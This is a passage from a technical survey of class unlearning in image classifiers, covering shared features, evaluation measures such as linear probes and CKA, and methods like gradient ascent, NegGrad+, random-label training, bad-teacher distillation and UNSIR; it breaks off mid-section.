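# Class unlearning by degrading shared neural representations: methods, and side effects on the retained classes

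## Shared features, removed classes and how success is measured

Class unlearning is the task of changing a trained classifier so that it stops recognising one or more classes but still recognises the rest. It is a branch of machine unlearning, which studies how to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most of the work uses image classifiers and small benchmark datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cat, dog, truck and airplane, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes. Because the images are labelled by class, researchers can count how many a model still classifies correctly. Many methods damage the model by raising its error on the unwanted class, training the model on wrong labels or weakening some of its weights. The model usually also uses the changed weights to recognise the other classes.

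### One feature extractor for every class

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer but the last, turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), its features. The final layer turns the features into one score per class:

f(x) = W h(x) + b

Each class has a weight vector (one row of W) and a constant (one entry of b). To score a class, the model multiplies each feature by the matching entry of that class's weight vector, sums the products and adds the constant. It predicts the class with the highest score.

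Suppose, to have something to calculate with, that a classifier has three classes and three features, which respond to fur, to a long snout and to metal:

| Class | Fur | Long snout | Metal | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Truck | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A photograph of a dog might have the features (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), which give it a score of 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.6 for dog, 1.0 for cat and −0.8 for truck. A photograph of a cat with the features (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) scores 1.6 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −0.8 for truck. Fur doesn't distinguish the two animals here, but it clearly separates both from the truck. Real features have no names and there are more of them (ResNet-18, the convolutional network used in most of these experiments, has 512), but the arithmetic is the same.

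A network learns to share features between classes without explicit instruction, because every training image passes through the same layers and adjusts the same weights. A feature that responds to fur, for example, lowers the error on both cats and dogs, so the network doesn't need a separate one for each class.

There is some direct evidence that classes do not have their own separate weights. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) marked, for each class, the half of the network's weights with the largest gradients, those to which the error on that class is most sensitive. They compared the marked sets using the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random halves would score about 0.33. On CIFAR-10, the sets for two different classes scored 0.397,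 and the set for one class scored 0.395 against the set for all the remaining data. These overlaps are only slightly above chance, so they hardly suggest a common block of weights that every class relies on. But the method also found almost no weights specific to a single class, which is a problem for attempts to remove a class by finding its weights.

### Two reasons to remove a class, and two goals

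Class unlearning divides the training data into the removed class and the retained classes. It differs from deleting single examples, because a classifier trained without fifty of its five thousand dog photographs would still recognise dogs, as it should.

People want to remove classes from models for several reasons. In face recognition, each class is a person, and European data protection law lets people request erasure of their data. A company's policy may forbid it to recognise a certain category. Another reason is to remove harmful content, though this work is mostly on models that generate text or images. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) lists hazardous knowledge and sexually explicit material among the targets of unlearning, but itself deals with deleting particular data.

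*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two easily confused goals behind these reasons. "Untraining" removes the influence that a given set of examples had on the model, while "unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole concept that the examples represent. The same person could want either. She might object to a company using her photographs, or to being identifiable at all, whatever the company used.

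The natural standard for the first goal is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch in the same way on only the retained classes. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) defines strong unlearning as producing a model that cannot be distinguished from the retrained one. Retraining is also the obvious way to unlearn a class, but it is slow. In the paper's experiments, retraining took about 155 minutes on CIFAR-10, while the approximate methods took between 1.5 and 6.5 minutes. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, retraining took more than 44 hours.

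One retrained model is an unreliable standard, because chance in training gives two runs on the same data different weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) therefore retrains ten models and tests whether an unlearned model falls within their spread. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compares each layer of the unlearned model with the average of a small group of retrained models.

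The second goal needs another test. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) calls a class unrecognisable if no classifier of a chosen type, newly trained on the model's features with the correct labels, identifies it at a rate above a small tolerance. The paper shows that retraining the model without the class fails this test, usually by a wide margin.

The same result can therefore be good under one goal and bad under the other. Suppose a newly trained classifier identifies the removed class 77% of the time from the retrained reference's features, but only 30% of the time from the features of an unlearned model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues hold that zero is the wrong target for such a test. They would count the 47-point difference as over-unlearning, which leaves its own trace because a model retrained without the class would not score that low. Cai and colleagues would count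 it as good progress, with 30 points to go. Neither view is wrong, but anyone who reports a lower number as better has adopted the second goal, knowingly or not.

### Why deleting the weight vector is not enough

Deleting the dog row from W and its constant from b takes almost no computation and stops a classifier from ever answering "dog". In the example above, the dog photograph then scores 1.0 for cat and −0.8 for truck, so the model labels it a cat. The deletion doesn't harm the other classes. A cat photograph that the model labelled correctly stays correct because its cat score is still the highest, and one that the model mistook for a dog may now be labelled correctly.

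The features, however, are still (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). Bhattacharjee and colleagues state formally that deleting the output unit gives zero accuracy on the removed class and leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Anyone with access to the features and some labelled dog photographs can fit a new dog row. In *Attaining Class-level Forgetting in Pretrained Model using Few Samples* (2022), Singh, Mazumder and Karim deleted the weight vectors of twenty CIFAR-100 classes from a ResNet-56. A simple classifier built on the network's features still recognised those classes 68.65% of the time, the same as before the deletion.

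More refined edits of the output have the same limit. *Machine Unlearning* (2020) introduced linear filtration, an early method that computes a linear map from the model's average predictions for each class to the predictions it should give after the removal, then folds that map into the final layer. *OSR* (2026) describes a filter that redistributes the output probabilities without changing any layer.

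Jeon and colleagues built such an edit to test how well it would perform. They froze the feature extractor and retrained only the final layer to copy the original model's scores, with the removed class's score set to minus infinity. The retraining took 6.2 seconds. Of the six methods compared, this one came second closest to the retrained reference on similarity of output probabilities and closest on membership inference, an attack used to determine whether an example was in the training data. Judged by its outputs, it was an excellent unlearning method, even though the feature extractor still held every feature of the removed class.

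Even better output tests could not show whether a model's hidden layer still holds information about a removed class. Suppose the original model's features are added to the hidden layer of a model that has truly lost the class, with connections of weight zero to the output. The new model gives the same outputs as the model without those features on every input, so no score that depends only on outputs can separate the two. Yet a classifier trained on the new model's hidden layer can recover whatever it could recover from the original model's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this construction in their proof.

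Deleting the class's row is enough if a service returns only labels and the aim is only that it never names the class. It is not enough if the company publishes the weights or sells the features themselves. In the case that worries Cai and colleagues, a face service deletes a person on request but keeps releasing face features, and a customer with a few photographs of that person trains a classifier on their features. This is the argument for changing the feature extractor, but doing so puts everything else the extractor does at risk.

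### The measures

The simplest measures of success are forget accuracy and retained accuracy. Suppose a model has unlearned the class "dog" and is tested on 100 photographs of each of ten classes, including dogs. If it labels 3 of the 100 dog photographs as dogs, its forget accuracy is 3%. If it labels 846 of the other 900 photographs correctly, its retained accuracy is 94%.

The second figure is an average, so it can hide a large loss in one class. Suppose the removal makes the model misclassify 36 more photographs, all of them cats. Retained accuracy falls by four points, to 90%, while accuracy on cats falls by 36 points.

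The retrained reference is a fairer baseline for retained accuracy than the original model, because having fewer classes to choose from makes classification easier. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.98% of the retained classes' test images correctly, while the reference retrained without one class reached 94.74%. With three classes removed, the figures were 94.00% and 95.37%. A method that leaves retained accuracy unchanged has therefore probably slightly harmed performance on those classes.

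A linear probe tests the features by keeping the feature extractor frozen and replacing the final layer with a new one, trained on labelled data that include the removed class. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which gave the method its name, notes that this training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution and the result depends on the features and hardly at all on luck. In the three-feature example, a probe trained after the dog row was deleted would find a row like the old one. The probe measures only whether a flat boundary can separate the classes, so a more flexible classifier might do better even when the probe scores low.

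The probe is just as useful on the retained classes. If retained accuracy drops from 94% to 80% but a probe still reaches 93%, the features are intact and the problem is in the final layer, so briefly retraining that layer would fix it. If the probe also reaches only 80%, the features themselves are damaged.

Probe scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how much data the new layer is trained on. Gao and colleagues used the full training set and reached 77.35% on the removed class from a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Jeon and colleagues got no more than 41% with 2% of the data, using the same kind of network and the same dataset.

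Prototype accuracy asks for something simpler. Average the features of each class, and assign every new input to the class with the nearest average:

predicted class = the k that minimises ‖h(x) − μₖ‖

where μₖ is the average feature vector of class k. If the dog average is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and the cat average (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), then a photograph with the features (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) lies at a squared distance of 0.03 from dog and 0.27 from cat, and counts as a dog. Nobody trains any weights. The measure therefore picks up whether a class forms a compact cluster, where a probe would be content with any arrangement that it can split off. Some versions average over the whole class; Habbati and colleagues use five examples of the removed class.

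The last measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the features of two models on the same inputs. Put the features of n inputs into a table X for one model and a table Y for the other, one row per input, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. With one feature per model it is just the squared correlation, which makes for an easy example. Take four photographs, two of cats and two of dogs, and a model whose feature has the values (1, 1, −1, −1). A model with the values (2, 2, −2, −2) scores 1 against it, because scale does not count. A model with (1, −1, 1, −1), which might respond to whether the animal is indoors, scores 0. One that mixes the two, with (2, 0, 0, −2), scores 0.5. With many features, CKA also ignores rotations, and it has to, since two networks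 trained separately will not put the same information in the same places.

Unlearning studies usually compute CKA separately on the removed class and the retained data, comparing the unlearned model with both the original and the retrained model, as *POUR* (2025) describes. Yong and colleagues found that on the removed CIFAR-10 class, retrained models scored only 0.80 on average against one another, so a score of 1 is not the right target. The original model scored 0.58 against the retrained models. On the retained data, the corresponding figures were 0.93 and 0.92. Leaving out a class therefore changed how the network represented that class, but had almost no effect on its representation of the retained data beyond that of a new random initialization.

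CKA alone is a poor detector of damage. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) points out that it is a single symmetric number, so it cannot distinguish features that disappeared from features that are new. A low score on the retained classes shows that their representations changed, but retained accuracy and the probe are needed to tell whether those classes are worse off.

### Why a model that never saw a class can still recognise it

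The retrained reference has a forget accuracy of zero, since it has never learned to give that answer. Its probe scores are another matter. Gao and colleagues measured them on three image collections, the third being Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The figures are accuracies on the removed classes, in percent:

| Collection | Classes removed | Original, linear probe | Retrained, linear probe | Retrained, prototype |
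|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.02 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.00 | 67.33 | 37.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.00 | 85.20 | 70.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.90 | 60.94 | 43.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 60.80 | 46.40 | 71.20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 66.08 | 30.36 | 44.30 |

This happens because features transfer between classes. A network that has learned to tell cats, horses and deer apart has features for fur, ears and legs, and these describe a dog quite well even if the training data contained no dogs. Engineers often rely on this when they take a network trained on one dataset and fit a new final layer for another. Singh and colleagues noted that few-shot learning, in which a model learns new classes from a few examples, also depends on it.

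The table fits this account fairly well. The probe on the retrained features gets worse as more classes are removed. The ten CIFAR-100 classes were two whole families of related classes, so the retrained network had not seen their near relatives either. One or two entries look odd. It is hard to believe that a network recognises a class better (85.20% against 75.00%) because it has never seen it. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and Tiny-ImageNet 50, so the rows with a single removed class deserve some caution.

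Comparison with an untrained network, whose weights are random, shows how much of this comes from learning. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, Cai and colleagues' probe identified removed classes 75.50% of the time from retrained features and 4.61% of the time from random ones. They also found that the more accurate a model was on the classes it had learned, the better a probe could recognise the classes it had not, and this held across many combinations of dataset and network. The gap is much smaller with the five-example prototypes of Habbati and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 41.5% for the retrained model and 25.5% for the untrained one, and on CIFAR-100 they are 25.5% and 22.4%. Five examples may be too few to make use of the features when the classes are as fine-grained as those in CIFAR-100.

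The transfer seems to start in the network's early layers. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) used CKA to compare the original and retrained models layer by layer, and found them highly similar in the early layers and less similar in the later ones.

All this has an awkward consequence for anyone who pursues the second goal. The retrained reference learned its features from the retained classes alone. Whatever in them still picks out dogs is there because it helps with cats, horses and deer. A method that changes the weights until dogs are less recognisable than they are to the retrained reference has to cut into exactly that. (The method of Cai and colleagues gets round this by leaving the weights alone and moving the features only of inputs that the model already takes for the removed class.)

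If an update to the three-feature classifier lowers the dog score by switching off the response to fur, the dog photograph's dog score falls from 1.6 to 0.7. The cat photograph's cat score also falls from 1.6 to 0.7, and its lead over truck shrinks from 2.4 to 0.6. The model still labels that cat correctly, but it might now label a cat in poor light as a truck. A real network has hundreds of features and many ways to compensate for losing one, and most methods keep training on the retained classes while they damage the shared features. The example therefore doesn't establish whether removing one class this way harms the others in real models, or which ones it harms.

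## Maximising the loss on the unwanted class

The most direct way to make a classifier worse at one class is to run its training in reverse. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Loss maximisation changes the same weights to raise the loss on the removed class. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trace the method to a 2020 paper by Golatkar and colleagues, who called it NegGrad. The update rule is that of ordinary training with one sign changed:

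θ ← θ + η g

Here θ is all the weights, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over examples of the removed class. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Loss maximisation adds the gradient, whereas ordinary training subtracts it, so the method is also called gradient ascent. It needs no data from the retained classes and no new labels.

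### What one step changes

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, where p lists the probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The dog photograph from the three-feature example gives these values:

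| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Probability p | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Correct answer y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error p − y | 0.33 | −0.39 | 0.06 |

In the final layer, the gradient for each class's weight vector is that class's error times the photograph's features. An ascent step therefore subtracts a multiple of the features (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) from the dog row and adds smaller multiples to the cat and truck rows. The truck row's weight on fur, which was −1, moves slightly towards zero. This slightly harms the retained classes, because fur is also evidence against a truck in photographs of cats.

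The error also passes back into the features. The gradient there is the error multiplied by the final layer's weights:

Wᵀ(p − y) = 0.33 w(cat) − 0.39 w(dog) + 0.06 w(truck) = (−0.11, −0.72, 0.11)

So the weight vectors of the retained classes affect where the features go. Ascent moves the dog photograph's features away from the dog vector and towards the others, mostly towards the cat vector, because cat had the second-highest score. If the features moved by half this gradient, they would become (0.84, 0.44, 0.16). The old final layer would then score the photograph 1.25 for cat and 1.13 for dog, and classify it as a cat.

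A training step cannot change the features of a dog photograph alone, because all the classes share the weights of the feature extractor. The gradient passes back through the extractor's layers, and the step updates their weights. This also changes the features of other images, by an amount that depends on how much their gradients overlap with the dog photograph's.

### A loss with no upper limit

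Cross-entropy loss falls towards its lower bound of zero as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, but it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The gradient is also a problem, because it grows as the model forgets the class. Suppose a model with three classes gives the scores (4, 1, 1) to an image of the first class. The correct class has a probability of 0.91, so the gradient with respect to its score has a size of 0.09. If ascent changes the scores to (−4, 1, 1), the probability falls to 0.003 and the size of the gradient rises to 0.997. The model no longer recognises the image, but ascent now pushes the correct class's score down eleven times as strongly as at the start.

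Gradient ascent speeds up as it proceeds, whereas ordinary training slows down because the error shrinks as the predictions improve. The error on each class score cannot exceed 1, but the gradient for the final layer's weights is the error times the features, and the gradient for the features is the error times those weights. If ascent makes the features and the weights larger, each increases the other's next step.

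A well-trained network makes the problem worse. It may give the correct class a probability of 0.999 on its training images, which leaves an error of only 0.001. With plain gradient steps, a learning rate high enough to start the unlearning can be far too high once the network begins to forget the class, while a rate that would be safe at that point might achieve nothing in the time allowed. The result therefore depends on the learning rate and on when the run stops.

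Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, ran ascent on CIFAR-10 with many settings and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. Some runs seemed to succeed when the task was to remove just ten random images. But repeating that success would require knowing the right learning rate and when to stop, and the natural guide to both is the retrained reference, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. They also warn against trying many settings and reporting the best one afterwards, because with a small enough set of images and enough runs, some run will look good by luck.

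The paper removes selected images, not whole classes, which affects how far its result applies to class unlearning. A model retrained without a random set of photographs still labels those photographs about as well as it labels test images. The paper gives an upper bound of 2 exp(−2nε²) on the probability that the two accuracies differ by ε or more, where n is the number of removed images. With 1,000 images and a difference of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. Using ascent to drive accuracy on such a set towards zero is therefore the wrong goal. When a whole class is removed, the retrained model's accuracy on that class is zero, so ascent at least starts in the right direction. But the retrained model's loss on the class is finite, and nothing in the update rule makes ascent stop at that value.

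### The digit 1 and the other digits

A small experiment in *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) shows what happens when an unlearning run continues past its goal. The model was a variational autoencoder, which generates images rather than classifying them. It had about 630,000 weights and was trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Mandal and Gottwald tried to stop it producing the digit 1 by gradient ascent on the loss for images of 1s, with a learning rate of 0.001.

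After 49 steps, the model no longer produced 1s or any other digit. Instead, it drew the complement of a 1 for every input. The model's loss includes a cross-entropy for each pixel, so ascent on images of 1s pushed its output towards something like the photographic negative of a 1.

Mandal and Gottwald needed an average of 0.024 seconds of gradient ascent to bring the share of generated 1s below 2%. At 5.1 milliseconds a step, that is about five steps, which suggests that their 530-step run had reached its goal long before it ended. Over those 530 steps, the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 20.7 to 612.3. When they alternated each ascent step with an ordinary training step on the other digits, it rose to 266.9, which is lower but still far above the starting value. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, both methods ended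 in numerical failure and white images.

This result comes from one small generator, and the paper promotes a rival method, so there was little reason to look for the gentlest settings for ascent. The MNIST runs used Adam, which rescales each step so that its size depends little on the size of the gradient, so a growing gradient can't be the main explanation there. The loss has no maximum and the run continued, which is enough to explain the result.

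### Training on the retained classes at the same time

The obvious repair is to keep training on the retained classes during ascent. NegGrad+, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts both aims into one objective:

minimise w · L(retained) − (1 − w) · L(removed)

L is the average loss on each part of the data, and w, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) used a version of this method as a baseline in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* and searched for w between 0.8 and 0.99. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) similarly limits the ascent by keeping its step size at a fraction c of the step size for the retained data. For plain gradient steps, the two approaches are equivalent, and w = 0.9 corresponds to c = 0.11.

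The retained term counteracts damage to the retained classes. Its gradient is nearly zero at first, because the model already labels the retained images correctly, but it grows as ascent increases their error. Suppose that a removed image has an error close to 1, and that it and a retained image pull the same network weight in opposite directions, with equal strength per unit of error. With w = 0.9, the two pulls cancel when the retained image's error reaches 0.11, so its correct class has a probability of 0.89. With w = 0.99, they cancel at an error of 0.01. A higher w protects the retained classes better, but it also makes ascent less able to change any network weight that they use.

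The term for the retained classes does not give the objective a minimum. If the loss on the removed class can rise without harming performance on the retained images, it can rise indefinitely, so the user still has to choose when to stop. The term also does not protect anything that the retained training data does not represent.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues demonstrate a subtler difficulty on very simple models. If a classifier has a single weight, and the removed and retained examples give the same average loss at every value of it, retraining without the removed examples would leave that weight unchanged. But combining ascent and descent in equal proportion cancels the two losses, leaving only the small penalty that training places on large weights. That penalty pulls the weight to zero, which destroys the model. Setting w to 0.9 would prevent this particular collapse, since 0.9 − 0.1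 leaves four fifths of the loss in place.

Their second example shows damage that later training may not undo. Fourteen points lie on a line, with five negative ones at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. A small classifier does best by getting 13 right and misclassifying the lone point at 3. Suppose two of the positive points at 4 must be removed. A retrained model keeps the same boundary and gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. With ascent, the two removed points cancel the two that stay, so the points at 4 have no effect on the objective. The best boundary under that objective gets the lone point right and the two remaining points at 4 wrong, which makes 10 out of 12. That boundary is also a local minimum of the loss on the retained points, so further training on them can leave the model stuck there.

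How much this matters for whole classes in real networks is an empirical matter. Mirlach and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a ResNet-18, and groups of twenty related Tiny-ImageNet classes from a Swin-T, a network of the transformer type. The figures are accuracies on the training images, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, retained | CIFAR-10, removed | Tiny-ImageNet, retained | Tiny-ImageNet, removed |
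|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Retrained reference | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| NegGrad | 55.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 99.7 | 19.7 | 38.6 | 0.0 |
| Training on retained data only | 86.4 | 0.0 | 52.8 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, NegGrad erased the unwanted class but also nearly half of everything else, while on the Swin-T it had no effect. The difference is probably due more to the learning rate than to the images. For the Swin-T, the search covered only rates of 0.00001 and below, with two passes over the removed data, whereas NegGrad+ ran for twenty passes at rates at least ten times as high. NegGrad+ protected the retained classes on CIFAR-10, but the model still recognised a fifth of the removed images.

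The method in the last row uses no ascent, yet the Swin-T still lost almost half of its accuracy on the retained classes. Some of the damage in the NegGrad+ row may therefore come from continued training at an unsuitable learning rate, although NegGrad+ did worse.

### A proof that a single step can succeed

Melamed and colleagues, however, prove that ascent works under precise conditions. They study two-layer networks whose hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts only the first layer. There are two labels, +1 and −1, and the task is to remove one training example.

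The proof rests on a known fact about such networks. If training goes on long enough, the direction of the weights approaches a solution of a maximum-margin problem: find the smallest weights that still classify every training example correctly with a margin of at least 1. At such a solution, the weights are a sum with one term per training example:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇N(xᵢ)

N(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, ∇N(xᵢ) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and λᵢ is a non-negative number that measures how much the example contributes.

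An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of yᵢ∇N(xᵢ), which has the same form as that example's own term. With the right step size, the step cancels that term and leaves the others unchanged. In a linear classifier, ∇N(x) is x, so if the removed example is at right angles to all the others, removing its term does not change their scores.

For the ReLU network, the cancellation is approximate. Melamed and colleagues count the step as successful if the new weights point in nearly the same direction as some approximate solution of the margin problem for the retained data. A retrained model must also be close to such a solution, but a network with hidden units can have several, so meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient for matching the retrained model. On artificial data drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, the model also kept its accuracy on new examples.

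Almost every condition fails when someone runs ascent for many steps on a class of photographs:

- The examples must be nearly at right angles to one another. This is common for random points in many dimensions but not for pictures of related things. The dog and cat photographs above have features with a cosine similarity of 0.87, where right angles would give 0.
- The step must have the right size for the example's own contribution. A second step of the same kind would subtract a term that is no longer there, and a long run does this again and again.
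- The starting point must be close to a maximum-margin solution for the data. After the first few steps of a long run, it no longer is.
- With only two labels, removing a whole class would leave one class and nothing to tell apart.

The paper also considers removing several examples, but it still assumes that examples are nearly at right angles to each other, and photographs of one class resemble each other more than most photographs do. So the proof does not conflict with the failures. In Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' one-weight example, the data overlap completely and ascent goes the wrong way, whereas in this proof the data hardly overlap and a carefully sized step is safe. The overlap between real classes is somewhere between these two cases.

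### Whether a worse answer is the right aim

Mirlach and colleagues object to the aim of ascent, whereas the earlier objections concern how to carry it out. Their objection applies to every method that works by degrading performance on the removed data, including training on random labels. They argue that a model that is wrong about an example is not the same as one that has never seen it. They add that such objectives can produce large or misdirected gradients, which move decision boundaries outside the intended region.

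In one of their experiments, they removed half the training images of one CIFAR-10 class and kept the other half. The retrained reference model still labelled 90.6% of the removed images correctly, since it had learned the class from the rest. After NegGrad, the model labelled only 0.2% of them correctly, and its accuracy on the retained images had fallen to 76.1%. Someone who wanted to withdraw only those images would have lost the model's ability to recognise the whole class, and a good part of its accuracy on the others.

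As an alternative, Mirlach and colleagues propose training the model to respond to the removed images as the original model responds to images it has not seen. They set aside some images before training, average the original model's output probabilities on a batch of them, and use that average as the target for the removed images, while continuing ordinary training on the retained data. This target makes sense for removing scattered examples but less sense for removing a whole class, because the original model recognises an unseen dog as a dog. In their whole-class experiments, they therefore drew the reference images from all classes, and the resulting model still recognised 3.4% of the removed images on CIFAR-10.

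The objection is therefore strongest when the goal is untraining. If the method is meant to remove the concept itself, the only remaining objection is the harm to other classes.

Some degradation methods also did well in the whole-class comparison. Mirlach and colleagues average each method's distance from the retrained reference model across four measures: accuracy on retained, removed and test data, and the success of a membership attack. On CIFAR-10, that distance was 21.0 points for NegGrad, 6.5 for NegGrad+ and 1.7 for their own method. SalUn, which trains a selected half of the weights on random labels, came closest at 0.8. On Tiny-ImageNet, their method came closest at 4.7 points, compared with 8.0 for SalUn and 22.5 for NegGrad+. NegGrad, at 35.8, was no closer than the original model.

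## Degrading a class with wrong labels, noise or suppressed weights

SalUn minimises the loss as in ordinary training, but on wrong labels. It came closest to the retrained reference in Mirlach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison. Other methods also damage a class without maximising a loss, by making the model imitate an untrained network, training it on artificial noise, shrinking selected weights or scrambling its internal activations.

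### Random wrong labels

Random-label unlearning gives each image of the removed class a label chosen at random from the other classes, then trains the model on it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) used this as a baseline. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) made it a method in its own right, which needs only a few training iterations on the relabelled dataset. Habbati and colleagues write the objective with a separate term for the retained classes:

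minimise L(removed images, wrong labels) + r · L(retained images, correct labels)

L is again the average loss, and r sets how much the retained classes count.

Both terms are ordinary losses, which cannot fall below zero. If training draws new wrong labels in every pass, as *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes, the lowest achievable average loss is higher because no model can predict which label will be drawn. With K classes, the best a model can do is give each wrong class a probability of 1/(K − 1), which gives a loss of log(K − 1), or about 2.2 on CIFAR-10. The gradient with respect to the scores is p − q, where p is the model's predicted probabilities and q is these target probabilities, so it shrinks as the model approaches the target. Gradient ascent has no such target. When *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) applied plain ascent to a language model, the loss on retained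 text exploded within tens of steps and the output became noise.

A bounded loss can still push hard in a harmful direction. The dog photograph from the three-feature example shows how:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Average random-label target q | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Push on the scores from random labels, q − p | 0.17 | −0.61 | 0.44 |
| Push on the scores from ascent, p − y | 0.33 | −0.39 | 0.06 |

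Ascent mainly raises the cat score, whereas random labels mainly raise the truck score, because half of the wrong labels are "truck" and the model gave that class almost no probability. Multiplying these pushes by the final layer's weights gives the push on the features, which is (−0.89, −0.78, 0.89) for random labels and (−0.11, −0.72, 0.11) for ascent. Random labels therefore push fur down and metal up about eight times as strongly as ascent does. The model needs fur to tell cats from trucks, so the retained term has to counteract this push.

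In real networks, some of the similarity between classes survives the random labels. Habbati and colleagues tested unlearned CIFAR-10 models on new images of the removed class and found that, for each removed class, one other class dominated the predictions. It was the same class whether they trained all the weights, a random half or the half that SalUn selects. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* found that the output probabilities for removed images were close to chance level. Both findings can hold because a class needs only a slightly higher probability than the others to become the predicted label. Near-chance outputs can also reveal the unlearning, because a model that had never seen the class would be more confident about some of those images. In a later comparison of eight methods, *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* found that random labels left the largest mismatch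 with the retrained model's features.

### Imitating an untrained network

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, replaced the random labels with the outputs of an untrained network. The model to be changed, the "student", starts as a copy of the original and learns from two "teachers". On images of the removed class, it learns to copy the output probabilities of a network with random weights, the incompetent or bad teacher. On retained images, it learns to copy the original model. The loss on each image is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities T and the student's probabilities S:

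KL(T ‖ S) = Σ Tᵢ log(Tᵢ / Sᵢ)

The sum runs over the classes and is zero when the two agree. *Selective Forgetting of Deep Networks at a Finer Level than Samples* (2020) earlier fitted the removed data to a random network and used a similar divergence term to keep the model close to its original state.

An untrained network usually spreads its probability fairly evenly over all the classes, including the removed one. With three classes, the target for "dog" on a dog photograph would be about a third, which the student can reach with finite scores. Random labels set that target to zero, which a model can approach but never reach. Training on the even target still pushes the photograph's probability of "truck" up from 0.06 towards about 0.33.

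Chundawat and colleagues acknowledge that the bad teacher may corrupt some of what the student has learned about the retained data, and they include the original model as a second teacher to prevent this. Its outputs carry more information than labels do. For the cat photograph in the example, the original model gives 0.61 to cat, 0.33 to dog and 0.06 to truck. The student learns to keep the probability of truck low, but also to keep the probability of dog at about one in three. Protecting the retained classes this way therefore preserves part of how the model represents the removed class.

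The bad teacher is meant to keep the model from giving conspicuously wrong answers. Chundawat and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has unlearned Boeing aircraft. It should still call a Boeing an aeroplane, because it has seen other aeroplanes, and an answer such as "mushroom" would reveal that someone had tampered with it. By this standard, their method forgets too much. In one test they removed rockets from a ResNet-18 that classified images into 20 broad groups, one of which contained rockets and other vehicles. A membership attack put the probability that the rocket images were training data at 0.98 for the original model, 0.52 for the retrained reference and 0.00 for the student. Retained accuracy fell from 85.78% to 85.05%.

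### Damage with noise, then repair

Both methods described so far need images of the removed class. In *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) considered a company that must delete a person's photographs immediately and can't use them even for unlearning. Their method, UNSIR (Unlearning by Selective Impair and Repair), uses the model itself to make a substitute for the photographs.

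They first freeze the model and start with an image N of random noise. They then adjust its pixels to

minimise −L(N, removed class) + 0.1 · ‖N‖

The first term maximizes the model's loss for the removed class on this image, so N becomes a pattern that the model is very unlikely to assign to that class. The second term keeps the pixel values from growing too large. Tarun and colleagues collect 20 batches of such noise.

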